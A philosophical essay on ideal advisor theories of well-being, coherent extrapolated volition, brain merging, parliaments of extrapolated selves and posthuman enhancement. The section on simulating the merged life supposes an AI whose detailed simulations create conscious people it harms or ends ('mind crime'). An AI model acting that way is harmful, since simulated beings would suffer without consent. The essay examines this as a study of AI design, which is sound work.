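Even if a perfect advisor were possible, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have any reason to care what the advisor wants. Norlin describes a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and that empathy may well lead the advisor to want the woman to stop. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may be unmoved. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would.

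This is awkward for defenders of full-information accounts, because many of them want a person's good to be something she could recognize as hers. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, such theories rest on the intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Murphy notes a similar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose a society's principles. Critics have asked why those choices should bind real people.

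Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with what she otherwise wants. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an advisor with empathy. Giang, who would like to care less about seriousness, could accept advice from a more relaxed version of himself. But the reply doesn't apply to a blunt woman who is proud of her bluntness. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them. Some surely would, if only because they assumed that a better-informed version of themselves had noticed something they missed.

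### Asking the advisor to know less

The simplest response is to stop requiring full information. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, which he thinks Rosati might accept. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions," in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. This approach has a precedent in how philosophers often explain color. On this view, a lemon is yellow if it looks yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions, and that person doesn't have to see it in every possible light.

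The advisor could also need to know only what bears on the choice. If Nadia were choosing between two newspapers, her advisor would need to know about their editors and their safety records but not about convents. The advisor would not need to live a long series of lives or change her character, so Rosati's doubt about her coherence and most of Sobel's objections would no longer apply. Nadia would also have less reason to find the advice alien, because the advisor would still be recognizably like her.

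But when Nadia is choosing between the convent and the newspaper, how each life feels is relevant to the choice. If the advisor doesn't know how they feel, she has only a description of them and may be missing what matters. If she does know, she faces the original problem of appreciating both. Norlin's definition has a similar ambiguity. Nadia is capable of knowing what it is like to be a nun, since she could become one, and what it is like to be a reporter, but she may not be capable of fully knowing both.

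### Accepting that some lives have no ranking

Sobel and Rosati both seem to assume that a good theory would rank any two lives. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* disagrees, observing that a theory of what a heap of sand is should be vague, because what counts as a heap is vague. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the convent or the newspaper would be better for Nadia. In that case, failing to choose between them would not be a flaw in the theory.

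This lets us use several advisors, each of whom understands one kind of life well. Suppose Nadia could also become a teacher or a debt collector, and that three ideal versions of her rank these lives as follows.

| Ideal self | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | Convent | Teaching | Reporting | Debt collecting |
| Reporter | Reporting | Convent | Teaching | Debt collecting |
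| Teacher | Teaching | Reporting | Convent | Debt collecting |

They could vote, but by two votes to one they prefer the convent to teaching, teaching to reporting, and reporting to the convent, so each of these lives loses to another. Giving each life three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third doesn't help, because the top three lives tie at six points each. Other voting rules might produce a winner here, but Nadia could still wonder why a complicated vote among imaginary people should sway her, especially if the winning side agreed for incompatible reasons.

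Adler's work suggests a more cautious rule, which ranks one option above another only when the advisors agree. He shows that this rule follows from a few plausible conditions, including that every advisor counts equally and that the ranking of two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two. If there are more than two options and the advisors might have any combination of rankings, this is the only rule that satisfies all his conditions. Adler writes about advisors with different moral preferences, but he thinks much of his analysis applies to other kinds of value too.

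Nadia's three advisors agree that debt collecting is worse than each of the other lives, which settles three of the six possible comparisons. This deals with the problem of too many voices, since the advisors no longer have to agree on everything. No advisor has to appreciate every life from the inside either, though each must know enough about the other lives to rank them. If the nun misjudges debt collecting because she has never tried it, her agreement with the other advisors is weaker evidence.

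The rule becomes less informative as the number of advisors grows. If each of ten advisors independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring the convent to some other life, all ten will prefer it only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Nadia's advisors would have more in common than independent judges, but they would probably disagree most about lives that require different temperaments. Nadia could then use the rule to identify some terrible options, but she would have to make the hardest choice herself.

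### Letting the actual person choose her advisor

She might be able to make it by choosing which of her ideal selves to trust. On this proposal, Nadia has reason to do whatever would be recommended by the ideal self she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. That self would act somewhat like a trustee, who looks after someone's interests without simply following her instructions. People already reason a little like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

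It may seem odd to let the actual Nadia make the final choice, since idealizing was meant to correct her ignorance and confusion. A defender can answer that every candidate is already informed and consistent, so Nadia can't end up with an advisor who mistakes poison for water. She is choosing among sound advisors whose disagreements no further information would resolve. She also doesn't have to pick the one most like her present self, and might realize that the reporter is who she has always wanted to be.

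Her choice also gives her a reason to listen. She can hardly object that the advice comes from a stranger if she chose the advisor because she wanted to be like her. The choice also settles the disagreement among the nun, the reporter and the teacher without a vote or a common scale. If she later wants to switch from the nun to the reporter, her ideal selves will by then be idealizations of someone who has made a commitment to the convent, and they will consider what she would lose by breaking it.

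The proposal is less successful against the objection that nobody can appreciate every life. If each ideal self must know everything about all the others' lives, Rosati's objection to the single advisor applies to each of them. The ideal selves are more plausible if each fully understands only her own way of life, but then none of them can tell Nadia how it compares with the rest. Nadia has to make that comparison herself, though she has never lived as a nun or a reporter.

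She can at least read memoirs by nuns and reporters, and spend a week with each. She knows something of silence and danger, and she may recognize in one of these women an ideal she already holds. A woman deciding whether her ideal self is a vampire would be choosing largely from a description. She might admire what she could understand of the vampire's life, such as the strength or the sense of purpose, without knowing whether those things made that life worth living for the vampire.

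## How extrapolated volition could take account of experiences nobody has had

Nadia could read memoirs by nuns and reporters before deciding which of her ideal selves to trust, but some choices lead to experiences nobody has had. Suppose engineers propose a device that permanently joins two brains, so that two people share their sensations, memories and intentions and gradually come to make decisions as one. Ruth and her husband Daniel could be among the first to use it, and Ruth can't tell whether she should want to.

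An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have to decide whether to help people merge, stop them or stay out of it. CEV is what humanity as a whole would want if, among other things, people knew more, but Yudkowsky pictures the AI working from a model of each person's mind. The AI would therefore need some idea of what Ruth would say if she knew more about merging.

### What Ruth could know

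Much of what Ruth doesn't know is ordinary information, such as how often the surgery would fail and whether Daniel would gain access to memories she would rather keep private. Once she has this information, her present wishes may settle some questions. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hunter-gatherer named Fred has never heard of AI. He couldn't say how to program one, and he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. Ruth can likewise object to a device that would let Daniel's will override hers, whatever merging feels like.

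It is less clear whether "knew more" includes knowing what an experience feels like. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI estimates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had her think for a year, and watched how her opinions developed over fifty years of growing up. Inserted knowledge needn't consist of sentences, so it could include knowledge of that kind. But he doesn't explain how to insert knowledge of an experience that has never occurred. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an AI alignment reference site, even terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

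An AI could carry out the clause in at least four ways.

| Procedure | What the AI starts with | What it gets | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe merging to Ruth | Her present mind and every fact about merging | The verdict of an informed woman who hasn't merged | She may still not know what merging is like |
| Predict her later verdict | A model of the couple and a theory of how merging changes people | A forecast of what they would say afterwards | Nobody can check the theory, and merging may have changed their preferences |
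| Simulate the merged life | Detailed models of both brains | The verdict of a simulated couple | The couple may be real people whom the AI is harming |
| Consult many versions of her | Many extrapolations of Ruth, some of them merged | The result of a vote or bargain | The result depends on which versions take part |

### Describing merging to her

The extrapolated Ruth could read a complete description of what each neuron would do, how merged couples would spend their days and what they would say about being merged. She could think it over for as long as she liked, but like Mary in her room, she might still not know what the experience is like. The description would also have to use words that come from the lives of separate people. If she read that she would share Daniel's surprise, she might imagine a strong form of sympathy, which could be quite wrong.

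The order of the facts might affect her verdict too. She might favor merging if she first heard about the end of loneliness, and oppose it if she first heard about the end of privacy. Arbital discusses a similar problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what he would ask for if he knew his preferences were circular. If his answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, the helper could fall back on something simpler, such as letting him choose his own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. By that standard, an AI that got different verdicts from Ruth by rearranging the same facts should make the device safe and leave the decision to her.

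### Predicting what she would say afterwards

The AI could instead predict what Ruth and Daniel would say after some years of being merged. Proposed simulations of people's future selves rely on data from others who have made the same choice, and here nobody has. The AI would need a theory of how joining two brains changes what people value, and it would have no cases to test the theory on. A vastly more intelligent system might have a good theory anyway, much as Mary's neuroscience might have let her predict that red would delight her.

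Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the couple would say they could never bear to be separate again. Yudkowsky describes a case where a predicted change of heart seems decisive. Fred plans to murder Steve and says it is to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would regard this kind of regret much as we regard Fred's regret at choosing a box with no diamond in it.

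The comparison works because Fred already accepts a principle that rules out his plan. Ruth may have no principle for deciding whether to become one person with Daniel. The merged couple might love their new life because they had discovered something valuable in it, or because a joined brain can't want to be separate, and the AI would predict that they would say the same words in either case.

One clause in Yudkowsky's definition of CEV might help, because it requires people's volitions to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would therefore check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what his volition is. Ruth could then exclude any desire that merging had produced. But she would exclude it without understanding its appeal, and the merged couple would presumably want to keep it.

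Yudkowsky avoids circles of this kind by starting from the actual person. He argues that the AI can ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more, rather than if she were already wiser by that same definition. It can then put the question again to the wiser person who results, keeping track of how far the extrapolation has moved from the actual person. In Ruth's case, this means consulting her present self first, but it doesn't settle whether a Ruth who "knew more" could be one who had merged.

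### Simulating the merged life

If the AI simulated both brains in enough detail, the simulated couple might actually experience merging. They could then judge it from first-hand knowledge, which a description or forecast can't provide. Nobody knows whether simulated brains would be conscious, but if they were, the AI would have created people in order to question them.

*Mind crime* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for cases in which an AI's own thinking does moral harm, for example because it contains conscious beings who suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that this could happen unintentionally if the best way to predict people is to use models so detailed that they are people themselves. It compares models of people with models of an airplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power. An engineer's model also has to represent the air flowing over the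 wings, and as its predictions improve, the calculation becomes more like a simulated flight. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind might be a mind, even though a simulated flight doesn't transport anyone.

The AI could harm such a person in several ways. If merging turned out to be agony, she would suffer it. Her life might end when the AI had its answer and stopped the simulation. The AI would also have merged her with someone else without her consent, to find out whether Ruth would consent. Because chance events affect how merging goes, the AI might run 1,000 simulations. If 5 percent ended terribly, 50 simulated couples would have suffered so that one real couple could avoid a possible disaster.

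Yudkowsky considered this problem in 2004 and pointed out that people can predict one another, at least roughly, without creating new people in their heads. He thought that forbidding conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but that the AI might still be able to predict humanity as a whole. For example, it might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree to something.

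The AI can predict a population's average rating more accurately if its mistakes about different people are unrelated. Suppose it predicts how people would rate merged life out of 100, with a typical error of 20 points per person. Across 10,000 people, unrelated errors would leave the average wrong by only about 0.2 points (20 divided by the square root of 10,000). But if an error about merging adds 10 points to every prediction, the average will be about 10 points too high however many people it includes. Such shared mistakes are much more likely with an experience nobody has had.

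Yudkowsky also worried that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting. For merging, the ban seems to remove what made simulation attractive, because a simulated couple who aren't conscious have experienced nothing, and their verdict is just another prediction. If they are conscious, they may know what merging is like, but the AI may be wronging them. In his later comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky said he still had no good idea how an extrapolated volition could evaluate conscious experiences without being conscious. He compared the task to modeling how things get wet without modeling any water.

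Human volunteers could at least consent. If a few couples merged and reported back, the AI would have some data, but Ruth would then be in the same position as the woman whose friends had become vampires.

### A parliament of versions

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson describe a method in which an AI would simulate many versions of Ruth instead of relying on one. The versions would be extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of them would form a parliament, where they would vote and make trades. The idea of a parliament comes from Bostrom, who proposed it for people unsure which moral theory is right. The versions of Ruth in the parliament needn't be ideal. Muehlhauser and Williamson use "extrapolated" for what a person would become through certain changes, which might not make her any wiser.

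Muehlhauser and Williamson offer the parliament partly as a reply to Sobel. It gives versions of a person from different ages a way to settle their disagreements, and it avoids his two objections about amnesia because it doesn't use amnesia. They are less sure that it answers his worry about an advisor who thinks the actual person would be better off dead. They also accept that if people can judge some lives only by living them, no member of the parliament can compare her own life with all the others.

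Suppose 75 percent of the versions of Ruth who have merged favor merging, but only 25 percent of those who haven't merged do. If 4 of the parliament's 12 members have merged, merging gets 3 votes from them and 2 from the other 8, so it loses with 5 of the 12 votes. If 8 members have merged, it gets 6 votes from them and 1 from the other 4, so it wins with 7.

The result has changed although neither group has changed its mind. If a share *s* of the members have merged, the share of votes in favor is

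0.75*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.25 + 0.5*s*.

This is more than half only if *s* is more than half. With these figures, merging wins whenever most members have merged, so the rule for choosing members determines the result.

Muehlhauser and Williamson recognize that choosing the members may require care. Their example is a person who would go insane in most of her possible lives, so a random selection would give the insane versions a majority. A neutral rule is hard to find in the case of merging. Equal numbers of merged and unmerged versions would produce a tie. The AI could instead include each kind of version in proportion to how likely Ruth is to become it, but that likelihood depends on what the AI does about the device. If it bans merging, almost all her likely future selves will be unmerged, only about 25 percent will vote in favor, and the ban will stand. If it makes merging so easy that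 almost everyone does it, about 75 percent will vote in favor, and that policy will stand too.

The outcome of the vote can also depend on how far ahead the AI looks. Suppose that on one path Ruth merges after twenty years, and the AI draws members evenly from every year it extrapolates. If it looks thirty years ahead, a third of the members will have merged and 42 percent will favor merging. If it looks fifty years ahead, 60 percent will have merged and 55 percent will favor it.

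Trading might help by taking account of how much the members care. In Bostrom's parliament, according to Arbital, a member who is very concerned about one decision can spend much of her limited influence on it. Suppose each of Ruth's 12 versions has 10 points of influence to divide among many issues. If, in the parliament where merging won by 7 votes to 5, the supporters spent 5 points each on the question and the opponents spent 8, the opponents would win by 40 points to 35. This seems fairer to a Ruth who dreads merging. But merging might make its supporters care more, and they could then win without better reasons.

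The members also need to know what will happen if they can't agree. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in Bostrom's original proposal, in which a randomly chosen member would become dictator. Suppose that 1 member in 100 genuinely wants to create hell for the others, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the members don't reach an agreement, the outcome for the other 99 has an expected value of at most

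(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01.

The other members would be better off accepting a deal that gave them nothing than refusing it, so the hostile member could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a good enough reason to start negotiations from some other arrangement. In Ruth's parliament, a single version of her could have this much power if merging had taught it to hate separate people.

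Less hostile members might not serve Ruth well either. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's paper suggests that each member might argue for the life that would make the actual person most like that member. A merged member would also have developed from Daniel as much as from Ruth, so his old wishes would influence a parliament meant to represent her.

### When the AI should hold back

Yudkowsky describes three ways extrapolation can fail to produce a usable answer, using terms he calls ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation;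 at a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument; and at a long distance, she would find the volition incomprehensible.

Ruth's versions disagree within each group, so her volition shows some spread. But suppose the AI could predict with certainty that she would be glad to have merged if she did, and glad to have stayed separate if she didn't. These verdicts would not count as spread, because both are predictable, or as the kind of muddle in the banana example, because she would be content either way. Her volition might still be distant, but Yudkowsky measures distance by how much explanation she would need. Ruth might understand every word when the merged couple said they were never lonely, and still not grasp what they valued about their life.

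Yudkowsky would give a volition less power to push people toward something the more distant it is, though a distant warning would keep more of its force than a distant recommendation. In his example, there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, enthusiasm from merged versions of Ruth might justify preserving the plans for the device, but it wouldn't justify urging anyone to merge. If the merged versions were predictably horrified, the AI would have a strong reason to intervene. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends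 itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

This caution makes sense for a change that people can't undo. But if merged life is much better than any life people have now, an AI that discounts praise from distant selves may keep them from it. Although he still wanted the AI to avoid guessing, Yudkowsky decided before he finished the document that the rules limiting the AI's influence might not belong in its initial design after all, because they could make that design too hard to replace with a better one.

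The further the AI extrapolates, the less likely people are to agree. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* attributes this partly to the clause about becoming more the people we wish we were, since people's ideals of themselves vary so much. A reader suggests that the AI should first find what people agree on and then extrapolate it. For merging, the AI would then start from an agreement among people who had never merged. If it extrapolated first, it could include people who had merged, but the result would again depend partly on how many of them there were.

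Where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, Arbital recommends that the AI leave matters alone. For example, it should protect people from an AI that would turn them into paperclips, but it shouldn't interfere with their pizza toppings. Merged and unmerged versions of Ruth might agree that nobody should be merged against their will, and the AI could enforce that. It is harder to justify leaving the rest of the question to individual choice, because if many people merged, those who didn't might have to compete for jobs with pairs who could think together, and staying separate could become a serious disadvantage.

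Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But he is certain that something in even a very good future would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would never have merged, so if a world of merged couples horrified her, she couldn't easily tell whether it was terrible or just unfamiliar.

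### Whether any one idealization is privileged

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines full-information accounts and similar theories of value. There are many ways to idealize someone, and they may produce different values. A defender of such a theory can't choose between them by checking which one gives the right answer because, on these theories, the idealized person's attitudes determine what the right answer is.

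Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world filled with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he can't explain to the actual Joe. The computation probably isn't conscious. The actual Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become so alien that his values should mean nothing to the actual Joe.

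One way to justify a particular idealization is to find a feature that would make it right for anyone, whatever their attitudes. Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate. Someone who has it won't drink gasoline thinking it is gin, and has nothing more to learn from the world. But two people who learn everything in different orders may end up with different values. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think it has shown them a better way to live, while an altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing.

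Merging could work like the novel. One test for brainwashing is whether an influence would have been just as persuasive with a different message, since that would suggest the message itself didn't persuade people. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually think they have been brainwashed.

The theory could instead let the actual person choose her idealization. Ruth might trust only those versions of herself who still have separate minds, which would exclude anyone who had merged. But she may be unsure whom to trust, and she can be wrong about it. If the theory lets her idealized self choose, it has to specify which one. The merged and unmerged versions might each approve of the process that produced them. Carlsmith considers such approval a weak test, because someone brainwashed into becoming a paperclip maximizer could approve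 of the brainwashing.

Having more copies of a person check each step doesn't clearly solve the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't think for a billion years. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

Perhaps most reasonable procedures would converge, or people could tolerate some vagueness. Carlsmith points out that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so this would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. Ruth's versions might similarly all reject a device that left her in constant pain, though they would still disagree about a painless one.

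Ruth might have reason to follow some procedure anyway, because she will gain if the procedures converge. But a reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that people with firm convictions have something to lose if the procedures don't converge. If Ruth already cares deeply about having a mind of her own, a fairly arbitrary procedure could lead her to give that up.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can't always aim to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions. He thinks she partly creates herself through her choices, and can treat her possible selves as advisors whom she trusts as much as she sees fit. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain in Harry Potter. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject such a self.

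Ruth can therefore consider her merged self's advice without having to follow it. This freedom is more useful to Ruth than to an AI acting for all of humanity, because if the AI chose which of everyone's possible selves to trust, its designers would be making a decision that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to leave to people.

### Advising well without defining the good

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that CEV doesn't have to meet the same standard as a full-information account. A full-information account defines what it is for something to be good for Ruth, so its answers must be plausible in every case. CEV is a method for finding out what is good for her, so it can sometimes be wrong and still be accurate enough to help design a future people would like.

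Yudkowsky describes CEV in a similar way. He wants it to give civilization "emergency first aid" and to work out what kind of system people would want next, which might not be CEV at all. He says it would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. In this limited role, the AI could do a lot of good without knowing what merging is like. It could stop a company from selling a device that killed one user in ten, or protect people whose partners were pressuring them to merge.

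The defense is less convincing about whether Ruth would be better off merged. The AI's advice can be accurate only if there is a standard for it to match. That standard could be the judgment of the merged couple, of a Ruth who had never merged, or of some combination. A more powerful AI might predict each of these judgments better, but it would still need a reason to choose one as the standard.

Also, some supporters of CEV can't fully use this defense. Arbital pairs the proposal with a theory of what moral questions mean. On this theory, asking what is right means asking what an idealized version of oneself would want, given all the facts, all the arguments, and perfect self-knowledge and self-control. If so, extrapolation determines the answer as well as helping an AI find it, and supporters of the theory have to specify whether the idealized Ruth has merged. Someone who rejects the theory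 can still use CEV as a method, but needs another account of what the method is meant to discover.

Arbital treats CEV as far too difficult for the first very advanced AI. That system would do more limited tasks, and people could agree in advance to use CEV for a later AI. If some couples merged in the meantime, the later AI could learn from their experience. But it would also extrapolate the wishes of a population that included them, so its answer might depend on how many people had merged before it began.

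## Whether present values can reach posthuman lives

Merging might make Ruth and Daniel *posthuman*, a word that writers use in very different ways. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan, the ability to stay fully healthy and active; cognition, which includes appreciating music and humor as well as reasoning; and emotion, the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to people and events. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people alive today, but he accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched.

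### Familiar goods and unfamiliar ones

Since one capacity is enough, the definition covers very different lives. Someone who was as healthy at 170 as at 25, but otherwise thought and felt as people do now, would be posthuman. Present values reach this life fairly easily, because people know what it is like to be well and most of them want it to continue. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41 percent would not have given up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28 percent would have given up at most one month in twelve. If people that old and ill want to keep living, a healthy 90-year-old probably would too.

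New emotions are harder to assess. Bostrom suspects that there are valuable feelings that human brains can't produce, and he compares us to children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. He also sketches a posthuman's life just after a 170th birthday, which sounds attractive largely because of familiar things like good health, close friends and helping others through misfortunes. The posthuman also plays a game that uses faculties nobody has now, but Bostrom says little about it except that it is beautiful, creative and more fun than anything from the first hundred years. A reader can want the health and the friends without knowing whether the game would add much.

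Bostrom gives another reason to expect great value among posthuman lives. Posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, so it would be surprising if the human range already contained all the best lives. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. It seems reasonable to suppose that so much land holds valuable resources.

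It presumably holds swamps and deserts as well. The best place a hundred scouts find will probably be better than the best place one scout would find, but the average scout will do no better than a scout sent alone. The argument therefore supports exploring if the tribe can compare what the scouts find and abandon the bad places, which would be difficult if every scout who reached a swamp came to love swamps.

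### From loving a life once lived to having reason to want it now

In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom relies on Lewis's theory that something is a value for us if we would want to want it once we were fully acquainted with it. Humans may lack the faculties needed to become acquainted with some posthuman lives. Our current dispositions could still make such lives values for us, which would give us a reason to explore them.

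He is more cautious in the 2008 paper. Even if everybody judged it desirable to become posthuman, he says, it might not be valuable on a theory of this kind, because people better acquainted with the change might no longer value it. He therefore offers his case as evidence that critics could overturn. But better acquaintance could also produce approval, and that approval could be misleading. If a woman can become acquainted with a posthuman emotion only by acquiring a new emotional system, her enthusiasm afterwards may show only what the new system disposes her to value.

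Not every new faculty raises this problem. Imagine a woman who loves Bach but can follow only two of the four voices in a fugue. An enhancement lets her follow all four, and she loves the music even more. She can't imagine beforehand how it will sound, but she already values hearing voices fit together, and that gives her a reason to want the enhancement.

A woman who finds music boring might have the same enhancement and afterwards think of little else. Perhaps she was always disposed to love music and only her poor hearing prevented it, or perhaps the enhancement gave her the disposition. The first explanation is more plausible if the engineers altered only her hearing than if they also altered what gives her pleasure. With a new emotion, they may be unable to add the capacity to feel it without changing what she cares about, since being able to feel an emotion such as love may partly consist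 in caring about new things.

Bostrom's argument therefore shows that some of what we value might be found in posthuman lives. The argument is more convincing for lives that extend something a person already cares about than for lives that would appeal to them only if they came to care in a new way.

### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people have good reason to refuse posthuman lives. According to Blackford (2021) in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* is a defense of moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. Agar rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond those levels. He mainly worries about what he calls transformative change, which alters a person's mental or physical characteristics so much that it warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her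 experiences, beliefs or achievements. She may then find that things she rightly treasured are worth much less to her.

Agar illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, according to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Aliens take over people in their sleep, and the victims keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values and identify with them completely. A victim would presumably be content with the result, but few viewers would see this as a reason to be taken over. Agar holds that a radically enhanced person's approval doesn't settle whether to undergo the enhancement either. According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, he thinks this is true however good her life is by her new values.

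Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives gentler examples. An enhanced judge might consider someone's lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels worthless, even though the person loves them for what they show about human beings. Agar says the person can be justified in rejecting the judge's authority. He doesn't think the lives of posthumans or chimpanzees are objectively inferior, but he thinks that, given his own values, it would be a mistake for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee.

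Bostrom replies to such worries by comparing becoming posthuman to growing up. Growing up changes a person's mind enormously, yet we would think it a misfortune if a child never did. He argues that if people normally went on to become posthuman, we would also think it a misfortune to remain human.

Agar agrees that children should defer to the adults they will become. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, because her adult self will be better informed and might object. But he connects the adult self's authority with the fact that children generally expect and want to grow up. On his view, an adult who expects radical enhancement should give her enhanced self similar authority, but others need not. This doesn't much help someone who is still deciding whether to be enhanced.

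Bostrom concedes part of Agar's case. He imagines a Mr. Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, and she deeply wishes that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if he gained many years and a better mind. Bostrom regards Mr. Bloggs as a special case, because he thinks people could keep most of their commitments as posthumans. Agar thinks that radical enhancement would be imprudent for the vast majority of people. They disagree largely about how many attachments would survive enhancement.

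Whether present values can reach posthuman lives surely depends on the enhancement. A longer healthy life needn't spoil anybody's enjoyment of Austen, and Agar says that this particular argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. A vastly more powerful intellect is a greater threat to such enjoyment. Bostrom points out that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, but those people are human, and we can infer little from them about a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

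Blackford objects that a person's present values can favor changing those values. Agar's argument would be straightforward if people valued keeping their current values, but many people are open to change, and some are frustrated by human limits. Such a person could choose enhancement for her own reasons, without deferring to her enhanced self. Blackford still thinks she should hesitate, because the result would be "doubly unknown". Enhancement would transform her, and nobody has been through it. A medical student can watch doctors and get some idea of how her values will change. The first person to undergo radical enhancement would be more like a young American who goes to Europe to find herself, but with much less idea of the risks.

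### What the reversal test can show

Some resistance to enhancement may just be what Bostrom and Ord (2006) call *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the present state. Their paper *The Reversal Test* describes a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent kept what they had and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service.

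The reversal test applies to anything that can increase or decrease, such as intelligence or lifespan. Someone who thinks an increase and a decrease would both have bad consequences overall has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most possible levels aren't better than those around them, so without an explanation we should suspect status quo bias.

Someone who opposes changing a trait in either direction may have a good reason. If everyone grew four inches taller, for example, people would have to replace clothes and alter buildings for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord therefore intend their reversal test to shift the burden of proof, not to show that change is always better.

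Agar can pass the test because he already favors moderate enhancement. He can say that a slightly better memory would be good, a slightly worse one would be bad, and one a thousand times better would be bad because it would destroy too much of what he cares about. On this view, the peak is somewhat above the present level, so he isn't defending the status quo. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak.

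Bostrom and Ord also aim the test at mistaken judgments about consequences, and they allow that attachment can be harmless. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord say these students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. Agar might say something similar about a reader's love of Austen, though a lifelong reader has better reasons for her attachment than a student who has owned a mug for a few minutes.

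The test is hard to apply to an experience whose feel is unknown. A completely new emotion has no present level to raise or lower. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether losing an existing emotion, such as romantic love, would be good. Most people would say no, but they know what they would be losing. They can therefore be sure that losing love would be bad and unsure whether gaining an unfamiliar emotion would be good without being biased toward the present.

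Bostrom and Ord can still object to treating the uncertainty itself as a reason to refuse. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen enormous benefits such as literature and humor. This is a fair warning against imagining only disasters. But it is modern humans who judge that literature made the change worthwhile, and Agar could ask what any of these benefits were worth to an Australopithecus.

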